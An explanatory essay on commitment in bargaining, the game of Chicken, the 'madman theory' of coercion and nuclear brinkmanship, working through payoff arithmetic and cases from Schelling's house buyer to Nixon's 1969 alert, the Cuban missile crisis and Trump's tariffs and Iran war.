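Anger, threats and mood swings leave the bargainer free to back down, and the other side knows it. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up that freedom, a step he called a commitment.

His example was a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. Before the bargaining ends, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. If the seller would accept less than $16,000, she must choose between selling to him at $16,000 and not selling to him at all.

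The bet works because it makes the buyer worse off at every price above $16,000. A buyer who merely says that $16,000 is his limit has an obvious reason to lie. Betting $5,000 changes his reservation value, the most he is willing to pay, so he only has to tell the truth about it.

Schelling argued that the bet works only under certain conditions. The seller has to know about it, or she will keep holding out for $18,000 and the buyer will lose a house he wanted. She also has to believe that it binds him. If she suspects that the third party is a friend who will let the buyer off, she will wait for the buyer to admit it. And the buyer has to act first, because a seller who has already bound herself to take no less than $18,000 cannot accept his terms even if she wants to.

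Schelling also saw ways for a commitment to fail after it is made. The other side may find a reading of the promise that lets the party that made it back down without breaking it, or may convince that party that the promise was never binding. The seller may also refuse out of spite, which Schelling treated as an exception. The experiments on opening offers suggest that such refusals are not rare, since many buyers who received a demand they resented expected the talks to fail.

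Few bargainers have a friend willing to hold a $5,000 bet, so in practice they rely on weaker devices, such as a public promise, a reputation for never giving in, or a representative with no authority to concede. Each makes backing down harder but not impossible, so the other side still has to judge how firm the commitment is.

### When both sides can commit

Schelling's buyer wins because the seller has made no such commitment. Suppose instead that a woman and her business partner are dividing 100, and each can commit to taking 70 before learning whether the other has committed. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 30. If both commit, their demands add up to 140 and they get nothing. The table lists her payoff first.

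| | He stays flexible | He commits |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **She commits** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash.

Whether she should commit depends on how likely he is to do so. Call that probability q. Committing earns her 70 when he is flexible and nothing when he is not, so she expects

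70(1 − q)

If she stays flexible, she expects

50(1 − q) + 30q

Committing is better for her only if the extra 20 she wins when he is flexible outweighs, on average, the 30 she loses when he has committed too. If q is the probability that he commits, this requires 20(1 − q) > 30q, or q < 0.4. If he commits 30% of the time, she expects 49 from committing and 44 from staying flexible. If he commits half the time, she expects 35 from committing and 40 from staying flexible, so she should stay flexible.

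The tactic therefore becomes less attractive as it spreads. In a large population where people drop whichever approach gets them less, the share who commit would settle at 40%. Both sides would then commit in 16% of negotiations and leave with nothing, and everyone would average 42, less than the 50 they would get if nobody could commit.

Harsher commitments make this worse. If partners commit to 90 instead of 70, a flexible person facing one of them gets only 10. A flexible person then has little to lose by committing, so committing is the better choice as long as q is below 0.8. When q reaches 0.8, 64% of negotiations fail and the average payoff is 18. Although each person chooses sensibly given what the others do, together they lose most of what they came to divide.

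These losses arise only when each partner commits without knowing what the other has done. If she learns in time that he is committed, she does better to take her 30, which is why Schelling stressed committing first and visibly. She therefore has a reason to avoid hearing his announcement, or to make her own sooner.

### Imitating people who never yield

In the example, commitment is all-or-nothing, and anyone who knows about it can recognise it. Outside such examples, a bargainer often faces someone who says he will never accept less than 70 but may be bluffing. A few people do mean it, and others can profit by pretending to.

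In 2000 the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul worked out how such a contest should go. Suppose a few obstinate bargainers always demand 70 out of 100 and never give in, and nobody can tell who they are. A flexible bargainer can make the same demand and hope to be taken for one of them. If two flexible bargainers both try this, each waits for the other to give in, and the longer either holds out, the more likely it seems that he is truly obstinate. Meanwhile, delay shrinks what they are dividing, say by 1% a minute. Giving in now brings 30, so waiting another minute loses about 0.3, but it gains 40 if the other side gives in first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 0.75% chance of giving in each minute. In equilibrium each side gives in at exactly this rate, and if both began with the same reputation, each can expect only the 30 he would have had by giving in at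 the start. If people already suspect one bargainer of obstinacy more than the other, he does better, because the other sometimes gives in at once.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this theory in the laboratory. They placed obstinate bargainers, programmed to stick to a fixed demand, among ordinary participants. As the theory predicts, participants copied the obstinate demand. Some instead opened with a demand modest enough to be compatible with it, which avoided a standoff.

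However, participants made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts. Either mistake substantially reduces a bargainer's earnings. In the example with a delay cost of 1% a minute, two imitators who give in at the equilibrium rate average 30 each. If both give in at half that rate, they average only about 21, so each would have been better off conceding immediately. People in this setting were tempted to pass for obstinate, and did so more than was good for them.

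Embrey and colleagues think the theory is most useful where people understand why some bargainers are obstinate. Their participants understood this because the experimenters had added the obstinate players themselves. A buyer who hears "I never go below the asking price" from a stranger has to guess how many sellers really mean it, and a seller who is bluffing gains only if that guess is high enough.

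The theory also changes when people can leave. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that good outside options can cancel the advantage of seeming obstinate. Suppose a man demands 70 out of 100 from a partner who can get 40 elsewhere. Accepting would leave her with only 30, so the more convinced she is that he won't move, the sooner she leaves. If he was flexible and only pretending to be immovable, he would lose a deal that he wanted too.

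## Does it help a leader to seem mad?

Hostile governments, unlike a buyer and a seller, can rarely walk away when the other side seems unwilling to compromise. But a government may still doubt that its opponent would go to war over the dispute. According to the madman theory, a leader can remove that doubt by appearing irrational.

### Threats that no sane person would carry out

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". His example was Lucius Junius Brutus, who played the fool so that the king of Rome would not think him dangerous. In the modern theory, a leader acts mad to seem more dangerous. The theory dates from the early nuclear age, when weapons had become so destructive that many threats to use them were hard to believe.

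Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out the theory in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". The political scientist Roseanne McManus describes his argument in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). A blackmailer threatens war unless another state meets his demand. War would be ruinous for both, so if the state thinks he is sane, it refuses, expecting him to back down. If he seems mad, it can't count on him backing down, so it weighs the demand against the risk of war and gives in.

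The blackmailer does not have to seem certain to attack. Let W be what a war would cost the victim, C the cost of conceding, and r the chance that a refusal brings war. Conceding is the better choice if

rW > C

If a war would be a hundred times worse for the victim than conceding, any risk of war above 1% is enough to justify conceding. Ellsberg's victim therefore only has to think that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything".

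Ellsberg described two ways to seem mad. A leader can be unpredictable, or he can be predictable but have strange preferences, such as not minding the losses a war would bring. Schelling thought that rationality could be a handicap in a conflict, and pointed out that people give way to mental patients who threaten to kill themselves. Neither man was necessarily offering advice. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave.

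### Why give in to someone who may attack anyway?

The main objection, also based on Schelling's work, is that a leader who seems mad has trouble assuring opponents that they will be safe if they comply. The threat "One more step and I shoot" stops a person only if he believes he won't be shot once he stops.

Let s be the chance that the leader attacks even after he gets what he asked for. Conceding then costs C + sW on average and refusing costs rW, so the victim should concede only if

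(r − s)W > C

Suppose the victim of a threat would lose 100 in a war and 5 by conceding, and refusing carries an 8% risk of war. If conceding guarantees peace, the expected loss is 5 from conceding and 8 from refusing, so the victim concedes. If the leader has a 4% chance of attacking even after a concession, the expected loss from conceding rises to 9, and the victim does better to refuse, although the threat is just as believable. A concession may also make the leader stronger, so a victim who expects war eventually has a reason to fight now.

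A reputation for madness therefore helps only if it raises r by more than it raises s. McManus uses this reasoning to distinguish four kinds of perceived madness. Opponents may think a leader calculates carefully but has extreme preferences, or that he sometimes acts without weighing the consequences. In either case, they may think his madness is confined to certain issues or provocations, or that it extends to everything he does. The table gives her prediction for each kind and her example of a leader who fits it.

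| | Calculates, with extreme preferences | Sometimes acts without calculating |
|---|---|---|
| **Only on some issues or when provoked** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) |
| **On everything** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him "half mad" but was certain Hitler would go to war if refused. Hitler also assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain and some of his colleagues believed this, or at least hoped it was true, and in September 1938 Britain and France gave way. Six months later Hitler occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, as the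 theory predicts once an opponent decides a leader's demands have no end.

In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a change that would end their military access to West Berlin. American officials had described him as emotional, impetuous and often drunk. His apparent instability worried the British enough that they wanted a compromise, but it did not move President Eisenhower, who thought that backing down would gravely damage America's position and accepted some risk of war. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

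British intelligence judged Saddam Hussein "by no means irrational" but thought his desire for power was unlimited. McManus argues that this view helped persuade the Bush administration to remove him rather than bargain with him, since no concession from him could have made the administration feel safe.

She presents these cases as a check that her theory is plausible. One leader per category is too few to test it, and other things also affected the outcomes, such as how much each opponent feared war. The cases do explain how "madman" could describe both a leader who got what he demanded and others who got nothing.

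### Nixon tries it

Richard Nixon met Khrushchev in July 1959, as vice president, and decided that the Soviet leader's outbursts were an act. Nine years later, Nixon named the madman theory. He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and to hear that he was obsessed with communism and had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days "begging for peace".

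Nixon thought he had seen such a threat work. Eisenhower believed he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through India's prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) found that State Department officials looked for this warning in 1965 but turned up only vaguer messages about "stronger" military action that might widen the war. Burr and Kimball think these messages probably did little to end the Korean War.

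Nixon took office in January 1969 and wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South as American troops left. Within a week, he and his advisers were discussing military actions that might "jar" Hanoi into concessions at the Paris peace talks. The military's first list of options included a feigned nuclear escalation. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird passed the list on with a note saying he was more impressed by the disadvantages than by the advantages.

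The threats grew through the year. In the spring the Navy began practising mine-laying in the Philippines so that Hanoi would think the United States was about to close Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, but this had no effect. On July 15 Nixon asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to tell Hanoi that without a solution by November 1 he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". In August he told Romania's president, who had his own channel to Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats. On September 27 he telephoned his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador. They had arranged the call so that Kissinger could pass on the message that the train had left the station.

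Kissinger's staff meanwhile planned the attack itself, under the code name DUCK HOOK. It began as a plan to mine the ports and grew to include heavy bombing. A planning paper from September listed nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railway lines. But Laird warned in October that the military's version could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without decisive results. Large antiwar demonstrations were also due in October and November, and Nixon, who feared the reaction if he attacked between them, called the operation off.

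Nixon instead ordered a secret nuclear alert. From October 13 to 30, American forces around the world changed their routines in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice. Bombers stopped training flights and went on higher ground alert, destroyers shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong, and in the last days B-52s armed with nuclear weapons flew circuits over Alaska. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) made public an October 17 diary entry in which Haldeman wrote that Kissinger had "signal-type activity" going on around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

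The alert was a strange signal for a leader trying to seem mad. Nixon's officials required the actions to be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Commanders did not know what the alert was for, and the Americans were not sure that anyone had noticed it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a briefing prepared for Laird a week into the alert, which included the question of whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking it up and, if so, with what effect.

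The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and some Soviet ships in the Red Sea turned round. A CIA memorandum of October 27, published by the National Security Archive, lists other Soviet activity but attributes some of it to a routine American exercise called High Heels. Intelligence officials had warned that Soviet listeners might pick up the exercise's practice messages about using nuclear weapons and connect them with the real movements. Laird had wanted to postpone the alert because planning for the exercise was well advanced, but Kissinger refused. Partly because of the intelligence warning, Laird agreed to limit the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

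*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) reports that the Soviets could not tell what the 1969 nuclear alert meant, and that some evidence suggests they took it for a warning about their border conflict with China. Even State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not settle its purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). The alert may have been meant to apply pressure over Vietnam or, in the other explanation the Federation gives, to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation, as does an order that the forces should look ready for "any eventuality on or about 1 November", the date of Nixon's ultimatum.

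November 1 passed without an attack or a concession. Burr and Kimball judge the strategy a failure. Nixon then turned to withdrawing American troops slowly while building up South Vietnam's army, and the Paris agreement of 1973 left North Vietnamese troops in the South. There is little sign that Moscow or Hanoi ever believed Nixon was mad, so the episode is better evidence of how hard that belief is to create than of how governments respond to it. Nixon wanted to frighten his opponents without starting a war or alarming the American public, and the precautions he took to avoid those risks made his threats less frightening.

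### Counting the leaders whom others call mad

McManus tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), which has the same title as the Rice Business article on mood swings. She measured each leader's reputation for madness by how often news reports described him with adjectives for it, and separated slight reputations from strong ones. She then tested whether a leader's reputation in one year predicted what happened the next. The results below come from her published correction, which fixed an error in her data on military power that had affected the original results.

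She first examined general deterrence, a leader's ability to keep other states from starting a dispute with him at all. She had 62,384 observations, each covering one state's opportunity to start a militarized dispute with another in a given year. A reputation for madness made a leader a more likely target. The risk was 0.7% in an average pair of states. She estimated that a slight reputation for madness would raise a risk of that size to about 1.1%, and a strong one to about 6%.

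Causation could also run the other way, since journalists and hostile governments may call a leader mad because they are already in conflict with him. McManus controlled for each side's recent disputes, and repeated the analysis without quotations, without American news sources and without English-speaking Western countries. A strong reputation for madness remained harmful each time. Such leaders may still provoke other states in ways the data do not record, but this is the strongest quantitative evidence on the madman theory, and it goes against the theory.

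She then examined what happens once a leader has started a dispute, counting the leader as more successful if the target did not respond with military action of its own. Targets responded in 42% of the 759 disputes she studied. Her estimates imply that this rises to about 59% when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness.

That figure is much less certain. Leaders with strong reputations started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect was no longer statistically reliable when McManus dropped quotations or averaged reputations over five years. The measure is also crude, because a target that does not respond militarily may still refuse the demand.

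A slight reputation for madness helped only when the leader's state held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military capabilities. McManus's estimates suggest that for a leader with a fifth of the capabilities, such a reputation would reduce the chance of a military response from 42% to roughly 15%. She argues that a weak state that gets its way can't easily come back for more, so a target can concede to its slightly mad leader without much fear of the next demand. A strong state can come back for more, and as the leader's relative power grew, the benefit of a slight reputation disappeared and the harm from a strong one increased. If she is right, seeming slightly mad can help the leaders of weak countries, but an American president is in a poor position to use the tactic.

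### What voters think of a mad leader

Governments acquire their reputations over years of conflict, so records of disputes cannot fully separate the effect of a leader's apparent madness from the effects of everything else about him. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, used five survey experiments instead. He found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in coercing foreign adversaries but significantly reduces his support at home. He considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found.

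Schwartz and McManus agree that madness can make a threat more believable, but they disagree about how much that helps. Schwartz thinks researchers have underestimated the benefits abroad and that the main obstacle is domestic. McManus finds few benefits abroad, because opponents fear what a mad leader will do after they concede.

The two studies may differ partly because of their methods. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of seeming mad on a particular threat, but its respondents don't have to deal with the leader afterwards. The governments in McManus's data did, and they could also challenge the leader before any threat was made. Her data therefore come closer to measuring the full harm of a reputation for madness. Both findings can be true if seeming mad adds a little force to a single threat but does more harm over a leader's whole career.

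Seeming mad can lose a leader support at home, which can also reduce his advantage abroad. In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (Responsible Statecraft, May 2025), Schwartz argues that voters want competent leaders and disapprove of one who seems crazy. Foreign governments know this and may doubt that he will have the political support to carry out his threats. Nixon kept his alert secret from Americans, and he canceled DUCK HOOK partly because of the prospect of demonstrations.

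### Trump's tariffs

Unlike Nixon, Donald Trump has used the theory openly. In 2017, when he wanted trade concessions from South Korea, his trade representative proposed giving the Koreans 30 days to make them. Trump reportedly told him to tell them instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In his second term, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the approach to tariffs "strategic uncertainty".

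In April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world's countries. They could hope to reduce them by lowering their own barriers to American goods, and the European Union, Vietnam and Israel soon offered to do so. Britain signed a deal in May with what Schwartz calls real but limited concessions. But markets had fallen sharply, and Trump had suspended many of the tariffs for 90 days before reaching any agreement. He also raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 145%, then temporarily cut it to 30% in May without any specific, substantive concession from Beijing.

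Canada had more trouble working out what Trump wanted. He justified tariffs on the country by citing its low defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade practices. In early October 2025 he spoke warmly of a deal with the prime minister, Mark Carney. Later that month he raised tariffs again because the province of Ontario had paid for advertisements supporting free trade, and he refused to meet Carney. Talks between the two countries broke down in August 2026.

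Seitz and Talmadge think the Canadians also had little reason to trust a deal. Trump made Canada renegotiate the North American trade agreement in his first term, then reopened the resulting agreement in his second. In the terms used above, conceding to him did not lower s enough.

The argument that the approach worked rests on how quickly the early offers came and on the British deal. Schwartz expects it to fail overall but says that critics who see no use in it are overstating their case. Seitz and Talmadge accept that Trump won concessions but attribute them to the size of the American economy. China, which could do serious damage in return, gave up little. Seitz and Talmadge add that his retreats in April and May taught other governments that he does care about costs, and that some people on Wall Street were calling him TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". A reputation for backing down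 makes it harder for him to seem mad.

Nobody can isolate the effect of seeming mad here, because no calm president made the same threats with the same economy behind him. Even which side appears to have conceded depends on the starting point. The 30% tariff on Chinese goods was a large retreat from 145%, but still higher than the tariff before April. A government that offers to lower barriers also gives up nothing until it lowers them. And when a leader gives several reasons for a threat, his supporters can count movement on any of them as a victory, while his critics can point to the others.

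### Trump and Iran

In the spring of 2025 Trump demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and threatened to bomb it if it did not make a deal. Iran refused, and in June American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites. The threat was real, but it failed, since a successful threat would have made the bombing unnecessary. The damage from the bombing was not a concession, because Iran had not agreed to it.

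By April 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. Trump said the United States would defeat Iran within weeks, and later that he had brokered a "great" ceasefire. *For Trump, results have often revealed the art of no deal* (Associated Press, October 19, 2026) reports that the war outlasted his prediction and the ceasefire quickly failed. Trump also said repeatedly that Tehran was desperate for a deal to end the fighting, which the Associated Press found to be untrue.

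Trump's defenders think this behaviour is deliberate. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (August 2026) suggests that his repeated claims that peace is coming, each followed by more fighting, may show him using the madman theory openly and regularly. But the political scientist Andrew Latham (2026) argues that the tactic is least effective where politics already feels most chaotic. Opponents who see wild behaviour every week cannot tell which outburst is about them or what would end it. In AlterNet's *Trump's 'madman theory' backfires*, the former American diplomat Alan Eyre expected Trump to sabotage the negotiations by moving his red lines and by what he said to the media.

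This is hard to judge because Iran has not explained its reasoning. Its leaders may have held out because they thought Trump was bluffing, because they thought he would attack whatever they did, or because what he was asking for mattered more to them than peace on his terms. Only the second would be the failure that McManus describes. The journalist Bobby Ghosh (2026), in *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For*, doubts that Tehran was the audience and argues that talk of a madman strategy was meant to persuade Americans that there was a plan behind the conduct of the war.

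## Did brinkmanship and threats win disputes between states?

Nixon hoped that Moscow and Hanoi would doubt his self-control. A government can also frighten an opponent who thinks it is sane, because a crisis between armed states can get out of hand without anyone intending it. In brinkmanship, a government uses this danger by raising the risk of disaster for both sides and waiting for the other to give way first.

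### The threat that leaves something to chance

Seeming irrational is one way to make a ruinous threat believable. Ellsberg (1968) lists three others in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, and leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational to do.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government making this kind of threat does something that makes war more likely, rather than saying it will start one, and lets the opponent decide how long both sides keep running that risk.

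Schelling compared brinkmanship to two people in a rowing boat, one of whom won't row. The idler won't believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both. But if the rower starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to, which gives the idler a reason to row. This works only if the rocking is dangerous. In Schelling's example, a government can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

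The danger comes from events the two governments don't control. A radar operator may report a false alarm, a frightened officer may fire, or one side may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. McDermott argues that human emotions also introduce chance, in ways that theories of rational deterrence do not predict.

Schelling therefore described the brink as a slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than the usual cliff edge. Anyone who walks onto the slope may slip and pull down the opponent roped to him. At a cliff edge, a person on firm ground can choose whether to jump, so nobody believes him when he threatens to.

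This kind of threat suits compellence, which means making an opponent do something, rather than deterrence, which means stopping him from doing it. A driver can deter another by parking across the road and leaving him to decide whether to collide, but to compel him, the driver has to start something that continues until he acts. Too large a risk would defeat the purpose, because the harm may come before the opponent has had time to comply. Schelling imagined a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up, and that nobody can stop until the opponent has complied.

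### How much risk is too much?

Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) uses "critical risk" to mean the chance of an American nuclear attack at which Soviet leaders would be equally willing to wait or strike first. The same calculation shows when a state in a crisis should give way.

Suppose that standing firm brings a state 100 if the opponent yields, that yielding brings it 40, and that a disaster is worth −1,000. If r is the chance that standing firm ends in disaster, standing firm is worth on average

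100(1 − r) − 1,000r

The state should yield if this is less than 40, which happens when r is above 60/1,100, or about 5.5%. In general, the critical risk is the gap between winning and yielding, divided by the gap between winning and disaster.

The risk of disaster in a standoff builds up over time. If it is 1% each week, it reaches 4.9% over five weeks and 5.9% over six. A state that expects its opponent to hold out for another six weeks should therefore yield now, even though no single week is very dangerous.

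The figure of 5.5% overstates the case for standing firm, because it is calculated as if the state wins whenever it avoids disaster. If the state has only an even chance of winning, and otherwise ends up yielding, its critical risk falls to 2.8%.

An opponent can also lower a state's critical risk by offering it something. If a concession makes yielding worth 80 instead of 40, the critical risk falls to 1.8%, so the opponent needs to create only a third as much risk to make the state yield. A government that wants to compel another therefore has good reason to offer better terms along with its threats.

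Since the two sides share the risk, the one with the lower critical risk should give way first. But neither knows the other's critical risk, and both have reasons to exaggerate their own. Historians don't know these values either, and if they infer them from who gave way, the claim that the more determined side won becomes true by definition.

### Berlin

The United States, Britain and France had kept troops in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, since the end of the Second World War. In his ultimatum of November 1958, Khrushchev demanded that they leave and that West Berlin become a demilitarized "free city". If they refused, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes to the city. Western governments would then have to accept the authority of a state they did not recognise or force their way through.

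Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, treat this as a nuclear threat because the Soviet Union carried out more than twenty nuclear tests that autumn and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. In his spoken threats, Khrushchev said only that he would retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first. But if the West had fought to reopen the roads, it might have come to see using them as its best option.

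Western governments could also use chance. Schelling considered what would happen if they sent an armoured column towards Berlin. The column might achieve little militarily, but the Soviets would face the risk of a war that neither side wanted and both might be unable to prevent. In March 1959, The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported Ellsberg's view that each side had to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to fight.

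The ultimatum won Khrushchev attention. The foreign ministers spent much of the summer of 1959 discussing Berlin in Geneva, and in September Eisenhower received him at Camp David. Khrushchev dropped the deadline there, and Western troops stayed in West Berlin.

Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. According to the American record of their last conversation, Khrushchev said his decision to sign the treaty in December was irrevocable, and Kennedy remarked that it would be a cold winter. In July Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and money. The Soviet Union tested about fifty nuclear weapons that autumn, but Khrushchev gave up the deadline in October. He was able to reverse his decision within five months, so it had never been a commitment in Schelling's sense. Western troops remained in West Berlin until 1994. Downes and Glaser code both ultimatums as failures.

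That verdict considers only Khrushchev's stated demand. He also wanted to stop East Germans from leaving through West Berlin in huge numbers, and East Germany solved that problem in August 1961 by closing the border and starting to build the Berlin Wall. Kennedy, who had promised to defend West Berlin, did not try to stop construction on the East German side. Fear of war may have held him back, but in that case Soviet power deterred the West from interfering without compelling it to give up anything it held.

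### Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly began sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of Washington and most major American cities. He planned to reveal them in November and use them to demand a settlement over Berlin. An American spy plane photographed the unfinished launch sites in mid-October.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, recount the Cuban missile crisis using histories that draw on White House recordings and Soviet archives. Kennedy's advisers at first seriously discussed only air strikes and an invasion. He chose a naval blockade instead, and announced it on October 22 with a demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Khrushchev called the blockade banditry and said his ships would ignore it, but those with the most sensitive cargo stopped or turned back. On October 28 he announced that he would dismantle the missiles and ship them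 home. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, but otherwise he seemed to have held firm until Khrushchev gave way.

In private, Kennedy also offered a concession. On the evening of October 27, his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and demanded an answer within about a day. He also told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey a few months later. The offer would be void if the Soviets mentioned it in public. The Jupiters were obsolete and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine, so removing them would do little military harm. Persuading Turkey was harder, because it valued the missiles as a sign of America's commitment to defend it. The United States removed them in April 1963.

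The Jupiters alone do not explain the Soviet retreat. Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before he heard about Robert Kennedy's offer to remove them, which only reinforced the decision. But by October 25 the Soviet leadership had agreed to withdraw if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and Khrushchev asked for that promise the next day. American pressure got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but in exchange for a concession the Soviets had requested.

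There is also evidence that a softer American stance would have led the Soviets to demand more. The Soviet leaders had agreed to "look around" for a better deal. When Khrushchev saw that the US Navy was letting civilian freighters through, and that the American columnist Walter Lippmann had suggested trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, he promptly demanded this trade in public. Level-of-aspiration theory predicts this response to an opponent who seems ready to give more.

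### A secret and its consequences

Only a handful of Kennedy's advisers knew about the promise on Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who later took the United States into full-scale war in Vietnam, did not. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) credits the journalist Henry Brandon with suggesting that, for certain key policy-makers, the approach to North Vietnam was "born of the Cuban missile crisis". McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, did know about the promise. In 1988 he admitted that by hiding it he and his colleagues had misled their successors into believing that standing firm had been enough. The war in Vietnam had many other causes, but for years officials who looked to Cuba for guidance relied on an account that left out the concession.

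The peaceful ending also makes the danger look smaller than it was. Ellsberg worked for one of the government's study groups during the crisis, and he and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They thought Khrushchev had to back down because he had far fewer nuclear weapons. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it between one in three and even.

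Ellsberg came to think the higher figures were right, because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. On October 27 a local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane, having read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The same day, the officers of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Three of them had to agree, and only two did. Schelling had pointed out that surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

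Dixit and colleagues modelled the crisis as a game of Chicken that lasts thirteen days, with a daily risk of disaster that rises from 1% to 75% and then to certainty. In their solution, the chance of disaster over the whole crisis is 58%. That figure is only as reliable as the daily risks, which they guessed. They also assumed that each leader considered nuclear war at most ten times as bad as losing the crisis, but report that using five or twenty instead made little difference.

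Under the critical-risk calculation, with the values used earlier, a state should accept a 20% risk only if disaster is no worse than −200. Either the leaders cared far more about winning than the example assumes, or they ran a larger risk than the dispute was worth. Dixit and colleagues infer from how long both sides held out that both must have been very tough, but allow that both may have underestimated the danger. How long they held out cannot show which explanation is right.

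### Do nuclear weapons help a state to compel?

Two crises are too few to show whether nuclear threats usually work, so political scientists have assembled larger samples. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) notes that two of the most widely discussed studies appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* in January 2013.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, which are demands that another state change something, backed by a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without a substantial use of force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded with 10 of their 50 threats, or 20%, compared with about 32% for other states. After the debate that followed, they restated their view in *Nuclear Weapons Are (Still) Poor Instruments of Blackmail*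 (2014).

In the other study, Kroenig (2013) examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A state with more weapons can expect to suffer less in a war than its opponent, so it should tolerate more risk. In the example above, if disaster were worth −800 instead of −1,000, the critical risk would rise from 5.5% to 6.7%.

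The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a target complied with a demand. Kroenig asked who won a crisis. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already had, so his victories may include successful deterrence. He also drew 52 observations from those 20 crises, because one crisis can involve several pairs of states. Pairs in the same crisis share many of the same events, so they provide less evidence than 52 separate crises would.

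Downes and Glaser object, more basically, that few of these cases involved a nuclear threat. By their count, only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states, and 17% of Kroenig's cases, included one. Kroenig assumes that nuclear weapons influence any crisis between states that have them. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt this, and say their own statistics test the value of having an arsenal rather than threatening to use it.

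Downes and Glaser therefore looked for every demand since 1945 that a government had backed with an explicit or tacit nuclear threat, and found ten.

| Year | Threat | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States against Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union against Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | Failure; they withdrew, very likely for other reasons |
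| 1958 | Soviet Union against the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union against the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States against the Soviet Union | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Success, with gains for both sides |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union against China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union against China | Return to border talks | Success |
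| October 1969 | United States against the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States against Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Failure; Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India against Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism and hand over twenty suspects | Failure |

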